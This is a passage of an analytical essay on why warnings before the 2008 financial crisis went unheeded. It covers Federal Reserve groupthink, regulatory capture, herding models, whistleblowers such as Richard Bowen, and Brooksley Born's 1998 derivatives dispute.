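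Macroeconomic theory encouraged this separation because it mostly described an economy by what people spend and produce. Housing counted because builders employ people and homeowners who feel richer spend more, but it mattered little who had lent the money. At the December 2006 meeting, members described an economy in which housing and car-making were weak and everything else was healthy. Bernanke, by then the Fed's chairman, noted that the weak part was about 15 percent of the whole. If that part shrank by a tenth, total output would fall directly by only 1.5 percent. This arithmetic is correct but leaves out the possibility that mortgage losses would stop banks from lending to the other 85 percent. VoxEU reports that in September 2007 the Fed's research director told the committee that much of the financial turmoil "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

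Golub, Kaya and Reay's *What Were They Thinking?* (2015) measured the Fed's attention more simply, by counting words and documents. Terms related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times in a single meeting, while members rarely mentioned subprime mortgages, CDOs or credit default swaps until 2007. Two to four public documents a year from the Fed and its regional banks dealt with securitisation, mortgage bonds or subprime loans from 2002 to 2004, and five to seven in 2005 and 2006. In 2007, when the losses had begun, more than 40 dealt with subprime lending.

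Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund that had borrowed enormous sums to bet on small price differences. In 1998 it nearly collapsed, and the Fed arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. One Fed governor told the committee that this was "an important episode for us to study". Yet Golub and colleagues found that the fund came up only twice in the committee's meetings from 1999 to 2006, both times in passing, and in only 12 of the 14,253 Fed documents they searched for 1998 to 2008.

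These counts are limited evidence of how insiders thought. The committee's main job is to set interest rates, so inflation was bound to fill its meetings, as Golub and colleagues accept. The public documents also leave out the confidential reports of the Fed's bank examiners. A low count shows only that people seldom discussed a danger, and they may have thought about it and honestly judged it small.

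Participants disagreed openly during the committee's long discussion of housing in June 2005. One staff economist thought houses might be overpriced by as much as 20 percent, another thought ordinary economic forces could explain the prices, and a regional bank president suggested that prices might be too low. Susan Bies, a governor with a particular interest in bank supervision, worried that lenders were repeating risky practices from the past. She said that supervisors could object if banks were keeping the riskier slices of mortgage bonds, but that in many cases the banks clearly were not. By the end of the second day she was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and what she called "a huge cushion".

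This comes close to the definition of groupthink. Members questioned house prices freely, but most took for granted that banks could absorb a fall. Some came closer to doubting this. Cathy Minehan, president of the Boston Fed, wondered whether new and untested credit default instruments might lead to turmoil across the system. Mark Olson, a Fed governor, said it was unclear whether the market for mortgage bonds would spread the risk efficiently or whether its investors would be the last to notice it. Answering Olson's question could have tested the assumption about banks. Golub and colleagues mention some further discussion in September, but no attempt to find out who held the bonds.

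They attribute the lack of follow-up to shared beliefs and to the way the Fed worked. Its leaders believed that central banks should concentrate on inflation, that investors' self-interest would usually keep risk in check, and that responding after a bubble burst was safer than trying to burst it. Recent experience supported the last belief, since the Fed had handled the fall in share prices after 2000 fairly well. Meetings left little room for unexpected questions. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, and the staff's forecast had so much influence that a former governor jokingly called it the committee's thirteenth member. The Fed's own bank supervisors rarely attended, and members mentioned their division only eight times between 1996 and 2007, according to VoxEU.

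### Capture without bribes

Shared training does not explain why the errors so often suited the financial industry. Critics of the Fed and other regulators explain this as capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. In the usual account, the motive is money. Officials may take bribes, depend on the firms for their agency's budget, or hope for a better-paid job in the industry. Golub and colleagues found no sign of this in the Fed's documents, though they note that public documents would be unlikely to contain it.

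Intellectual capture occurs when an overseer adopts the outlook of those it oversees because it defers to their knowledge or standing, without being bribed or pressured. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thought this might have happened to IMF staff, who were "sometimes in awe" of the American and British authorities. Some deference was sensible, because those authorities had confidential data on their banks and employed many able economists, just as AI companies today have knowledge that governments lack. But the IMF's job was to give a second opinion, which is of little use if it just repeats the authorities' own view.

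The law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, described how a similar process could work between regulators and banks through identity, status and relationships. People trust members of their own group more than outsiders. In one experiment, trainee Swiss army officers trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. People also favour those of high status. Players in a bargaining game offered more money to opponents whom the researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but really almost at random. And people are more easily persuaded by those they know socially, such as the parents of their children's classmates.

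Kwak thought all three favoured the banks. Many regulators had colleagues who had left to work for the industry, and few people became bank regulators to protect borrowers. In 2010, he writes, officials who were setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who turned out to work for the institution's regulator.

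An official under this kind of influence sincerely believes that what is good for the banks is good for the public, and may gain nothing by it. Rules against gifts, or against moving straight from an agency to a bank, would therefore not be enough. The theory is also very hard to test, because an official who reached the same view by studying the evidence would behave in much the same way. In the 1990s, for example, there were respectable arguments for deregulation that an official could accept without having met a banker. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part had been to distinguish cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016), he conceded that critics were right to ask how anyone could prove it.

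### Telling capture from agreement on the evidence

The two explanations make different predictions. If officials follow the evidence, they should reach similar conclusions from similar facts, whoever the facts concern, whereas if they defer to standing, their conclusions should depend on who is involved.

The IMF's treatment of Ireland and Britain is close to a test of whether its staff deferred to large rich countries. Both countries had property booms and banks that relied on borrowing in the markets, and the same unit of the IMF's European Department covered both. Staff warned Ireland that its financial system was exposed to an overheated property market. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that in Britain, staff worried that falling property prices would reduce consumer spending but did not discuss the effect on banks. Officials from other countries told the office that large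 rich countries "were given the benefit of the doubt". The comparison is the best evidence of deference in the office's evaluation, but it is not conclusive, because Ireland's boom was larger relative to its economy, and even there the IMF called the outlook for the financial system positive in 2006.

Deference, however, does not explain the case of Iceland well. The country's banks grew from about 100 percent of national output in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent, and in 2007 the IMF still called its prospects "enviable". Nobody at the IMF can have been in awe of Iceland's power. A shared belief that rich countries with open markets were safe is a better explanation. That belief also seems to have persisted after the crash. The Japan Times' *Airing IMF's dirty laundry* (2016) reports that a later evaluation of the IMF's work on the euro crisis found a tendency to think that Europe was different.

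A cleaner test would hide the country's name. Reviewers could judge a country's debts, house prices and bank funding as shares of its output without knowing which country it was, then judge the same figures with the name attached. If they were more lenient when they saw "United States", they would have to explain what they knew about the country that the figures left out. To test Kwak's theory, researchers could compare supervisors who work inside a bank's offices with colleagues who read the same files at headquarters. A consistent gap would suggest that closeness to the bank had changed the on-site supervisors' judgement. It might also mean that they had learned something useful there, so they would need to write it down and let others check it.

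The IMF nearly ran a test of this kind. In 2001 it began a regular exercise that used common indicators to identify countries at risk of a crisis, but it included only emerging markets. In 2003 and 2004 some senior staff and board members suggested extending it to rich countries. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office could not fully establish why this was not done, but some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments that they were on the list. In 2009 the IMF built a version for rich countries and tried it on data from 2006, and the United States, Britain and Iceland all came out as high risks. Its designers already knew which countries had got into trouble, so the result does not prove that the exercise would have identified them in time.

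## The view that careers and pay rewarded silence

The senior IMF staff who thought that contrary views could ruin a career were describing fear rather than a shared belief in the official view. People can doubt that view and still keep quiet because they expect to be punished for speaking. John Maynard Keynes stated the general rule in 1936: "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

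As Rajan had pointed out, managers who lose money along with everyone else can blame the general crash. A manager who refused to buy mortgage bonds in 2004 would have earned less than her rivals that year and the next two. Her employer could not easily have told bad judgement from bad luck, and might have replaced her before the crash showed she was right.

### A manager who expects trouble and buys anyway

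In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein modeled this problem mathematically. Two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Either may be skilled or unskilled, and neither they nor their employers know which. Skilled managers receive real evidence about the investment, while unskilled ones receive noise that looks like evidence.

The model's main assumption is that two able managers see the same evidence. Two managers who disagree therefore cannot both be able, so a manager who contradicts a colleague casts doubt on the ability of both. If two managers agree and turn out to be wrong, their employer may conclude that both are able but saw misleading evidence.

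Suppose half of all managers are able, an able manager's evidence is right 80 percent of the time, and everyone else's is no better than a coin toss. Both managers start out thinking that trouble is 60 percent likely. The first sees reassuring evidence, lowers his estimate to about 45 percent and buys. The second sees alarming evidence, but she can infer from his purchase that his was reassuring. The two cancel out, so her estimate remains 60 percent.

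If she refuses to buy and trouble comes, her employer knows that the two managers were not both able, which leaves three equally common pairings. The chance of this result is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, if only she is able; 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10, if only the first manager is able; and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, if neither is. Her employer therefore puts the chance that she is able at 0.40 out of 0.75, or 53 percent. If she refuses and trouble does not come, the same method gives 0.10 out of 0.75, or 13 percent. If she buys, her employer learns nothing about her, because he knows that anyone in her position would have bought.

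| The second manager's choice | Chance she is able, if trouble comes | Chance she is able, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to buy | 53% | 13% |
| Buys | 50% | 50% |

Refusing alone barely helps her if she is right and hurts her badly if she is wrong. Since she thinks trouble is 60 percent likely, refusing gives her an average of about 37 percent, compared with 50 percent for buying. She would have to be about 92 percent sure of trouble for refusing to be the better choice.

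*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) showed that managers may copy each other even if able managers do not see the same evidence. One of its cases is close to Rajan's worry about rare, large losses. Suppose a manager thinks an investment has a 60 percent chance of earning $10 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $20 million. It would lose $2 million on average, so her employer would want her to refuse. But if he judges her by how often she is right rather than how much her mistakes cost, she is better off buying.

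In both versions the managers can only buy or refuse, and nobody else sees their evidence. Real insiders can often hand over files or calculations, which lets an employer judge their reasons before anyone knows the outcome. A credible warning should therefore harm its author less than a prediction made without evidence.

People also follow others for the more innocent reason that the others may know something. An investor who sees two competitors buy may sensibly set aside her own doubts. Everyone after her may do the same, leaving a large crowd confident because of what two people saw. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, reported that if each person's own evidence is right 55 percent of the time, about 43 percent of these chains of imitation end in the wrong choice. They also warned that trading records rarely show why people acted alike. Distinguishing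 fear from honest imitation requires knowing what people thought and what happened to those who spoke up.

### Shiller, Bowen and Prince

Robert Shiller admitted to this kind of caution in *Challenging the Crowd in Whispers, Not Shouts* (2008), a New York Times column written after the crash. He recalled sitting on a panel of economists that advised the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from 1990 to 2004. He told the panel that he saw bubbles in shares and housing, but did so "very gently", because he felt that people who strayed too far from the consensus risked losing their place.

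Shiller was a Yale professor, so he was risking influence and his colleagues' respect more than his living. In 2000, while still on the panel, he published the first edition of *Irrational Exuberance*, which argued that shares were badly overpriced. If his memory is right, he gave the officials who could have acted a milder warning than he gave his readers.

Shiller had little more success when he spoke plainly. In 2005 he told two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC, that the country was in a dangerous housing bubble. He urged them to make lenders check that loans suited borrowers. By his account, the response was that some staff had raised the same concerns and that officials were not taking any of them seriously. Shiller's fear of exclusion can explain why he softened his message, but not why officials who heard his blunt warning did so little.

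Raising an alarm can also help a person's career. Robert Toll, chief executive of a luxury home builder, told a reporter that Shiller was "selling himself", according to Yale Alumni Magazine. Toll had an obvious interest in high house prices, but Shiller did have a book to sell. A motive on either side is a reason to check the evidence, but it does not show who was right.

Richard Bowen had much more to lose. Citigroup promoted him in early 2006, and he oversaw more than 220 underwriters, who check whether loans meet the bank's standards. His job included checking samples from about $50 billion of prime mortgages that the bank bought from other lenders each year. Managers had been hearing that 95 percent of the sampled loans passed. Bowen found that this figure included loans that would pass only if missing documents turned up and confirmed the lender's claims. On a proper count, 40 percent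 passed, 55 percent lacked required documents and 5 percent broke the bank's rules.

Citigroup had promised the buyers of these loans that the loans met its standards, so the buyers could make it take back defective ones. A missing document could make a loan defective even if the borrower did not default. Bowen also testified that the chief risk officer reversed many of his underwriters' decisions to reject subprime loans. Staff received quarterly memos celebrating growth in lending, and the bank climbed from thirteenth in the mortgage industry in 2001 to third in late 2006.

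Bowen began warning managers in June 2006, and his own manager joined him. On 3 November 2007 he wrote to Robert Rubin and three other senior people to ask for an investigation by people from outside his division. He told them he had been "agonizing for some time", according to American Banker's *Citigroup Executive Warned of Subprime Risks*. He then spent hours on the phone with the bank's lawyers while other managers gradually took over his duties. On 6 February 2008 the bank gave the last of his underwriting work to others and assigned him to "Special Projects". A week later it put him on paid leave.

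Citigroup maintained that it had reviewed Bowen's concerns and corrected the problems. At the 2010 hearing, other Citigroup executives blamed unexpected economic events for the bank's troubles, according to a Reuters report carried by EdgeProp. Bowen told the hearing that he did not know whether any executive had acted on his warnings, the Red Deer Advocate reported.

The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it, because Bowen had warned managers for well over a year before he lost his duties, and the bank was already trying to cut staff. Even without proof, any colleague who saw a senior underwriter write to the bank's top management and lose his duties within about three months could conclude that it was safer to keep bad news quiet.

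In the 1980s, Bowen had tried to introduce risk controls at an Oklahoma bank, which fired him and failed two years later. He told the Commission that he regretted not fighting harder. Most people would probably have learned from being fired not to fight at all. Lo (2016) pointed out in *The Gordon Gekko Effect* that employees who fit a firm's culture tend to do better, while others feel pressure to adapt or leave, which strengthens the culture. After enough years, a firm may have few doubters left, and from outside it will look as if everyone simply agreed.

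Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, made the best-known remark about this pressure. In July 2007 he told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans to private equity firms, which borrow heavily to buy companies, though people often quote the remark as a confession about subprime mortgages.

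He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that private equity firms had been driving very hard bargains and that no single bank could credibly walk away from the business. If Citigroup had told its bankers to sit out for a year until terms improved, he said, they would have left for competitors. On this account, even a chief executive who saw the danger could not act on it alone without losing his bankers. Rajan remembered two people from the private sector asking central bankers to "stop us" in 2005, and they may have felt the same.

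Prince's explanation is convenient for him and incomplete. Citigroup could have made fewer of these loans, or held more capital against them, without leaving the business. Following the crowd also did not save his job. He resigned on 4 November 2007, the day after Bowen sent his email. But he had run the bank for four years by then, and a more cautious chief executive might not have lasted that long.

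Career pressure explains the behavior of bankers better than that of Federal Reserve officials. Fed governors had terms of up to fourteen years, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for cause. They still cared about their standing, and some may have thought about later jobs, but fear of dismissal does not explain well what Kohn said at Jackson Hole. Thousands of tenured economists were just as secure, and few warned of a crisis.

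### What happened to people who exposed fraud

Three men at two institutions are too few to show how common such pressure is. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out weak ones such as those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They then read roughly 800 news articles on each case to work out who first brought the fraud to light.

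Employees had done so in 27 cases, and in 10 of these they stayed anonymous. Of those who were named, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

Auditors suffered too, losing a client half the time when they exposed its fraud, compared with about 15 percent of the time when another outsider did. Journalists fared better. Within a year of breaking such a story, 18 percent had a better job and none had a worse one, while 10 percent of comparable colleagues moved up and 12 percent moved down. The groups were small, with 16 auditors and 17 journalists, but the pattern is what one would expect if careers matter, because auditors depended on the companies they exposed and journalists were paid to find news.

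These figures could be wrong in either direction. Dyck and colleagues noted that people who speak up have presumably decided that doing so is worth the consequences, so those who kept quiet might have faced worse if they had spoken. But an employee who told a manager about a problem and saw it fixed would not appear in a sample of public scandals. Some employees may also have gone public because they had already lost their jobs. Of the named employees, 29 percent sued for wrongful dismissal, and it was not clear whether the dismissal or the disclosure came first.

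Fraud also differs from systemic risk. A fraud has already happened, it is illegal, and documents can prove it. Someone who warns that legal business may bring down the financial system can be right about the danger and still look wrong for years. American law offers cash rewards for exposing fraud against the government, but these have no obvious equivalent for forecasts. On the other hand, a forecaster does not usually accuse colleagues of a crime, so colleagues have less reason to retaliate. The 82 percent figure is good evidence that companies punish some people who bring bad news, but it does not measure how often they punish people who warn of a crisis. Bowen's case is closer to fraud, because he reported defects he had already measured.

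### Denial that spreads through a group

In the explanations so far, the people who keep quiet at least suspect that something is wrong. The Princeton economist Roland Bénabou (2013) proposed in *Groupthink* that people may instead hide bad news from themselves, and are more likely to do so when their colleagues do.

In his model, everyone in a group receives the same news, so nobody has private knowledge for others to copy. How well each person does depends on both their own decisions and their colleagues'. People also feel hope or dread about the future. Someone who receives bad news can accept it and stop investing, or explain it away and stay hopeful for a while but make worse decisions.

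In Bénabou's model, the same people with the same bad news can settle into either realism or denial. In one solution to his equations, an employee who explains the news away loses 78 points of well-being through bad decisions. If her colleagues accept the news and stop investing, the firm's prospects are poor but not terrible. The hope she would gain from denial is then worth only 60 points, so she accepts the news too. If her colleagues keep investing, they make the eventual loss much larger. Escaping this more frightening truth is worth 96 points, so she joins them in denial.

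Denial spreads like this only when colleagues' mistakes do serious harm. If a bank makes ordinary mortgages that stay worthwhile in a mild recession, an optimistic colleague who keeps working hard makes the bad news easier to bear. Bénabou expected denial to spread where the worst outcome is disastrous and people cannot easily leave. He also expected it to spread from managers to workers, because a deluded manager can put workers out of a job, which is much more harm than a deluded worker can do to a manager.

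Plain self-interest and denial lead to different predictions about pay. If people take risks because others bear the losses, giving them a larger stake in the firm should make them more careful. But in Bénabou's model of denial, tying people's fortunes more closely to their colleagues' actions can make them less willing to look at bad news. Rajan proposed that managers keep some of their pay in the assets they manage. That might still work for someone who controls a fund, but it might do little to make a mid-level banker with company shares more careful, because the value of those shares depends on thousands of other people's decisions.

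The two accounts also imply different private behavior. Someone protecting a career should be more candid in an anonymous survey and should quietly move their own savings out of danger. Someone in denial would give the same answer in public and in the survey, and would leave their savings where they were. Bénabou noted that Bear Stearns employees held about 30 percent of its shares until the end and lost their savings along with their jobs.

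That is some evidence against the idea that they knew what was coming, and people who had honestly misjudged the odds would have kept their shares too. But it is weak evidence about the people at the top. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. People who had already taken out that much could still profit from the boom even if their remaining shares became worthless.

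Experiments support part of Bénabou's theory. In one that he cites, researchers told people how they ranked on intelligence and looks. The participants adjusted their opinion of themselves less after bad news than after good news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact rank. This is evidence that individuals resist unwelcome facts about themselves, but it does not show that denial spread through Citigroup. Bénabou knew of no formal study that had tested the idea on a whole firm or market.

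If Bénabou is right, protecting people from being fired would bring out more warnings but would not make anyone listen. Once colleagues have committed their money and effort, a warning may only take away their hope, and they may turn on whoever gives it, even if that person threatens nobody's job. Yet before any bad news arrived, the same people would have wanted someone to be free to tell them. Bénabou concluded that organisations should set up protections for dissenters in advance, because people may no longer want them when they are needed.

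## The view that nobody who heard the warning could act on it

Protecting dissenters helps only if the people who hear them can act on the warning. An institution with alert, honest staff can still fail if the staff who know about a problem work in one office, those with the legal power to fix it work in another, and those who are supposed to be responsible for it work in a third. The IMF had a mild form of this problem because its country teams seldom read what its market specialists wrote. In American finance, the divisions were between separate agencies, each with its own laws and congressional committees.

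Dividing authority among agencies can prevent bad rules. Suppose four agencies judge proposed rules independently, and each approves 80 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of bad ones. If all four must agree, about 41 percent of the good proposals pass and fewer than 1 percent of the bad ones. If any agency can act alone, nearly all the good proposals pass, but so do about 76 percent of the bad ones. A government that fears needless rules more than missed dangers may reasonably require unanimity.

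### The derivatives dispute of 1998

Brooksley Born's CFTC enforced a law that required futures, which are contracts that set a price now for a later sale, to trade on a regulated exchange unless the agency exempted them. In 1993 it had exempted many swaps, which are private agreements to exchange payments, as long as they were individually tailored and made between large or sophisticated parties. For example, a company with a $100 million floating-rate loan might agree to pay a bank a fixed 5 percent on that amount and receive the floating rate in return. If the floating rate averages 6 percent, the bank owes the company $1 million for the year. The $100 million is called the notional amount, and it is much larger than the sum at stake. The CFTC put the notional amount of the main kinds of swap at $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, more than two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994, but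 estimated their market value at about $860 billion.

In April 1998 Born told the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brought together the heads of the main financial agencies, that she wanted to ask the public whether the rules were still adequate. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* includes notes taken by an unidentified person. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the financial community was "petrified" and warned that the Treasury would announce that she had no jurisdiction if she went ahead. Greenspan worried that the business would move to London.

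Born published her request on 7 May. She asked whether swap dealers should have to register, hold minimum capital or report their trades, and whether to allow clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and pay if one of them cannot. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and was open to loosening its rules as well as tightening them. Existing exemptions stayed in force, and any new restrictions would apply only to later deals.

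Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said the same day that they had "grave concerns". On 5 June they sent Congress a bill that would stop the CFTC from writing new rules on swaps, protect some existing contracts from legal challenge, and have the Working Group study the market for a year. In the Treasury's text, the ban on new rules would last until Congress authorised the CFTC's budget for the years after 2000.

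### The opponents' reasons

Summers gave the fullest defence of the bill in late July, in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. He said everyone had let the market grow for ten years without settling whether swaps were legally futures. He argued that the CFTC implied many were when it asked how to regulate them. The SEC made the same point.

This mattered because a 1982 law banned most futures on the shares or bonds of a single company and gave the CFTC no power to lift the ban. If swaps on such securities were futures, they were illegal. A bank that had lost $10 million on one might argue in court that it owed nothing because the contract had never been valid. Summers listed credit derivatives among the contracts in danger.

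Summers also argued that the market did not need new rules. He said most of the parties were sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves from fraud and from partners who failed to pay. He thought manipulation was harder than in farm goods because nobody could easily corner the supply of a major currency. He put the burden of proof on those who wanted regulation. He reported that some dealers were pulling back from selling tailored contracts to farm businesses, and that a software company had chosen Britain over the United States because of the uncertainty.

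Born told Congress that jurisdiction depended on the type of contract, not on where it was traded. *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (Born, 1998) points out that the Working Group itself had written in 1994 that the CFTC could reconsider its exemptions and add conditions. Her staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none. She doubted that a market worth trillions was so fragile that "mere governmental examination" would upset it.

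The legal problem was real, but it came from the 1982 law, and the June bill contained a separate clause to deal with it. Congress could have passed that clause alone. Stopping the CFTC from writing rules was instead meant to prevent regulation that the other agencies thought unnecessary. Summers replied that the mere prospect of rules unsettled the market. Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, saw the problem with this at the time. "By this argument, we could never discuss possible regulation of any market," she wrote in an email that the Project On Government Oversight published.

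Banks and brokers had obvious reasons to agree with the Treasury. The securities firms' trade association, SIA (1998), told the CFTC that the agency lacked jurisdiction and that Congress should decide. *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, repeats a report that Summers telephoned Born and said that 13 bankers in his office were predicting the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. Rubin later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the industry's opposition had been insurmountable. His account is better evidence of the industry's influence than the story about the bankers, although it also shifts some of the blame away from him. The industry's self-interest and influence do not make the legal argument wrong.

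The agencies were also competing for authority over swaps, and Born was defending that of her own agency, the CFTC. She told Congress that the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC had already testified that they wanted to divide the CFTC's powers over swaps among themselves. A House version of the bill gave the Treasury three seats on the group that would study the market and the CFTC one. It also left the SEC free to finish its own new rules for large derivatives dealers, which is hard to explain if the only worry was that new rules would frighten the market.

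### Long-Term Capital Management and the law of 2000

In July Born promised not to propose new rules until Congress returned in 1999. On 23 September the Treasury told her that Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund, was in trouble. In testimony on 1 October (CFTC, 1998), she cited press reports that the fund had less than $1 billion of capital left, with which it had supported as much as $125 billion of securities, as well as derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion. The fund's creditors put in about $3.6 billion and took 90 percent of it.

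The CFTC had received daily reports of all the fund's holdings on American futures exchanges, but no federal regulator had received reports of its swaps, because no rule required them. The fund had apparently also refused to give its trading partners initial margin, a deposit against possible losses, and they reportedly did not know how much it had borrowed from others. Summers had trusted these trading partners, as sophisticated institutions, to look after themselves. His side could reply that the creditors had paid for the rescue and the financial system had survived.

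Born asked Congress not to restrict her ability to act. Later in October, Congress barred the CFTC, with limited exceptions, from proposing or adopting new rules on swaps until 30 March 1999, so that the Working Group could study derivatives and hedge funds. The ban added only about three months to the delay Born had already promised, but Congress passed it after an event that gave her a much stronger reason to act.

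Born left office in June 1999. That November, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which included a new CFTC chairman, recommended in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) that many derivatives be excluded from the CFTC's oversight. Congress largely followed the recommendation in December 2000, passing a law that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, "codified the unregulated status of certain derivatives". The notional value of derivatives traded off exchanges worldwide rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008.

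### How far Born's proposal would have reached

Most of that total had little to do with the crash. The swaps the CFTC counted in 1998 were bets on interest rates and currencies. Three members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, argued in their dissent that derivatives not tied to credit played no significant part in causing the crash.

Credit default swaps contributed to the crisis, but it is unclear whether the CFTC could have regulated them. The CFTC's 1993 swap exemption did not name them, though its definition of a swap covered "any other similar agreement". If they were futures on company bonds, the 1982 law banned them. The CFTC would probably have needed help from Congress or the SEC to write sensible rules for them.

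Born's proposal would not have changed how lenders made mortgages, how banks turned them into bonds or how investment banks borrowed overnight. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the largest losses on CDOs fell on banks that had arranged them, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on guarantors such as AIG. Rules for swap dealers might have restrained AIG, but they would have done little about the ordinary CDO slices that the banks kept.

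AIG had sold protection on about $79 billion of mortgage-related products. If a rule had made it set aside 5 percent of that at the start, or nearly $4 billion, it might have sold less. Clearing houses would have helped less, because the CFTC expected them to handle mainly simple, standardised contracts, and AIG's swaps on CDOs were neither. A reporting rule might have mattered most, because it could have shown that one company was selling protection to many banks, if someone at the agency had added up the reports and seen why the total was dangerous.

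In 1998 Born was only asking questions, and AIG sold most of its protection on subprime CDOs years later, in 2004 and 2005. The claim that she would have prevented the crisis therefore assumes several further steps that nobody had yet taken. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the 2000 law made it harder for any later CFTC chairman to notice AIG and act.

### Gramlich and the subprime lenders

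The Fed already had most of the powers Edward Gramlich wanted to use, so he did not have to fight other agencies. In about 2000, he proposed to Greenspan that the Fed send examiners into consumer finance companies owned by bank holding companies (firms that own banks). These lenders made many subprime loans, but Fed examiners did not routinely check how they treated borrowers.

Responsibility for mortgages was split among federal and state agencies. One federal agency supervised national banks, another supervised many savings institutions, and the states shared the supervision of state banks with the Fed or the FDIC. Some states licensed mortgage brokers without supervising them. John Dugan, the former head of the agency for national banks, stressed that it had authority only over those banks and the subsidiaries they operated (Dugan 2010).

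Yet the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Subprime Lending* concluded that Congress had "unquestionably" authorised the Fed to write mortgage rules for every type of lender. A 1994 law also let the Fed prohibit unfair or deceptive mortgage practices, though the Commission found that the Fed used this power sparingly. The Fed issued broad rules under that law in July 2008, after the subprime market had collapsed.

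The Fed could also supervise the finance companies that bank holding companies owned, although its power to punish them may have been less clear. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fed Favored to Oversee BHC Non-Bank Subs* reports that Congress's auditors urged Congress to give the Fed "clear authority" over such firms. But the Fed did not wait for a new law. In early 2004, according to National Mortgage News' *Fed Eyes Holding Company Subprime Lending*, Gramlich announced that the Fed had begun monitoring these firms and that they made 43 percent of all subprime loans. That figure is hard to reconcile with his 2007 remark that these lenders were not the big problem, unless their share had fallen sharply by then.

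In 2007 Greenspan told the Wall Street Journal why he had been opposed. He said there were a great many small lenders and misconduct was hard to detect. In his view, examining the lenders would have taken a huge effort, might have found little, and could have made it harder for people with weak credit to borrow. These are reasons to think examinations weren't worthwhile, and none of them depends on the Fed lacking power. The number of lenders is also a weaker objection to Gramlich's plan than to a plan to examine every lender, because he wanted to start with companies that belonged to groups the Fed already supervised. Examining three or four of those companies would have given some idea of what a larger effort would find.

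Gramlich did not press very hard. He told the same newspaper that he had not really pursued the idea once Greenspan opposed it. In a letter to Greenspan shortly before he died in September 2007, he called the episode a small incident and wrote that he would have made more of it if he had felt strongly at the time. He may have been being kind to an old colleague, and Greenspan himself made the letter public. But the letter is consistent with the Federal Reserve Board's interview with Gramlich, in which he defended the Fed against its critics in the Senate. He did speak publicly about abusive lending, including in a March 2001 speech cited by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. But his main concern was harm to borrowers, so even if he had pushed his proposal forcefully, he would not have been warning Greenspan that the banking system was in danger.

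### How much power was missing

Of these officials, only Born clearly wanted to act and could not. Congress could have ordered dealers to report their swaps at any time, and the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC could have asked it to. Instead, the three agencies asked Congress to restrain Born because they thought her questions did more harm than the market did. Divided authority explains how she lost, but only her opponents' beliefs or the industry's influence can explain why they opposed her.

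The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management also suggests that officials can often find a way to act once they are convinced of a danger. The Fed did not supervise hedge funds, but it brought the fund's creditors together within days. Britain provides another rough check. By the end of 2001 a single regulator supervised its banks, insurers and securities firms, but the country still suffered a run on Northern Rock in 2007 and had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland a year later.

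Divided authority probably did the most harm by letting officials avoid finding out how large the danger was. No agency had a duty to add up who owed what to whom, so an official who thought the danger small never had to check. Greenspan said on 7 May 1998, in remarks Born later quoted to Congress, that nobody would know how vulnerable the derivatives market was "until we have it really tested".

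### Three ways a warning fails and the records they leave

Sometimes a warning never reaches the people who can decide. The Fed's seven-member board had the power to write mortgage rules, but Gramlich took his proposal to Greenspan and the board never voted on it. Rosen emailed her doubts about the Treasury's case, and it is unclear whether President Clinton heard about them. Clinton said in 2010 that he had been wrong to take his advisers' advice on derivatives. When a warning is stopped this way, investigators should find emails or drafts among junior staff and nothing on the subject in the minutes of the people in charge. A warning given only in conversation may leave no record, and Greenspan could not remember Gramlich's.

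In other cases the warning reaches someone who lacks the power to act. Born was in this position during the moratorium, and the law of 2000 put later CFTC chairmen in much the same one. These officials tend to leave a public record of requests for authority, legal opinions and refusals. An agency can also claim to lack power as an excuse for inaction, so investigators should check whether the agency, like Born, used the powers it had and asked for the ones it lacked.

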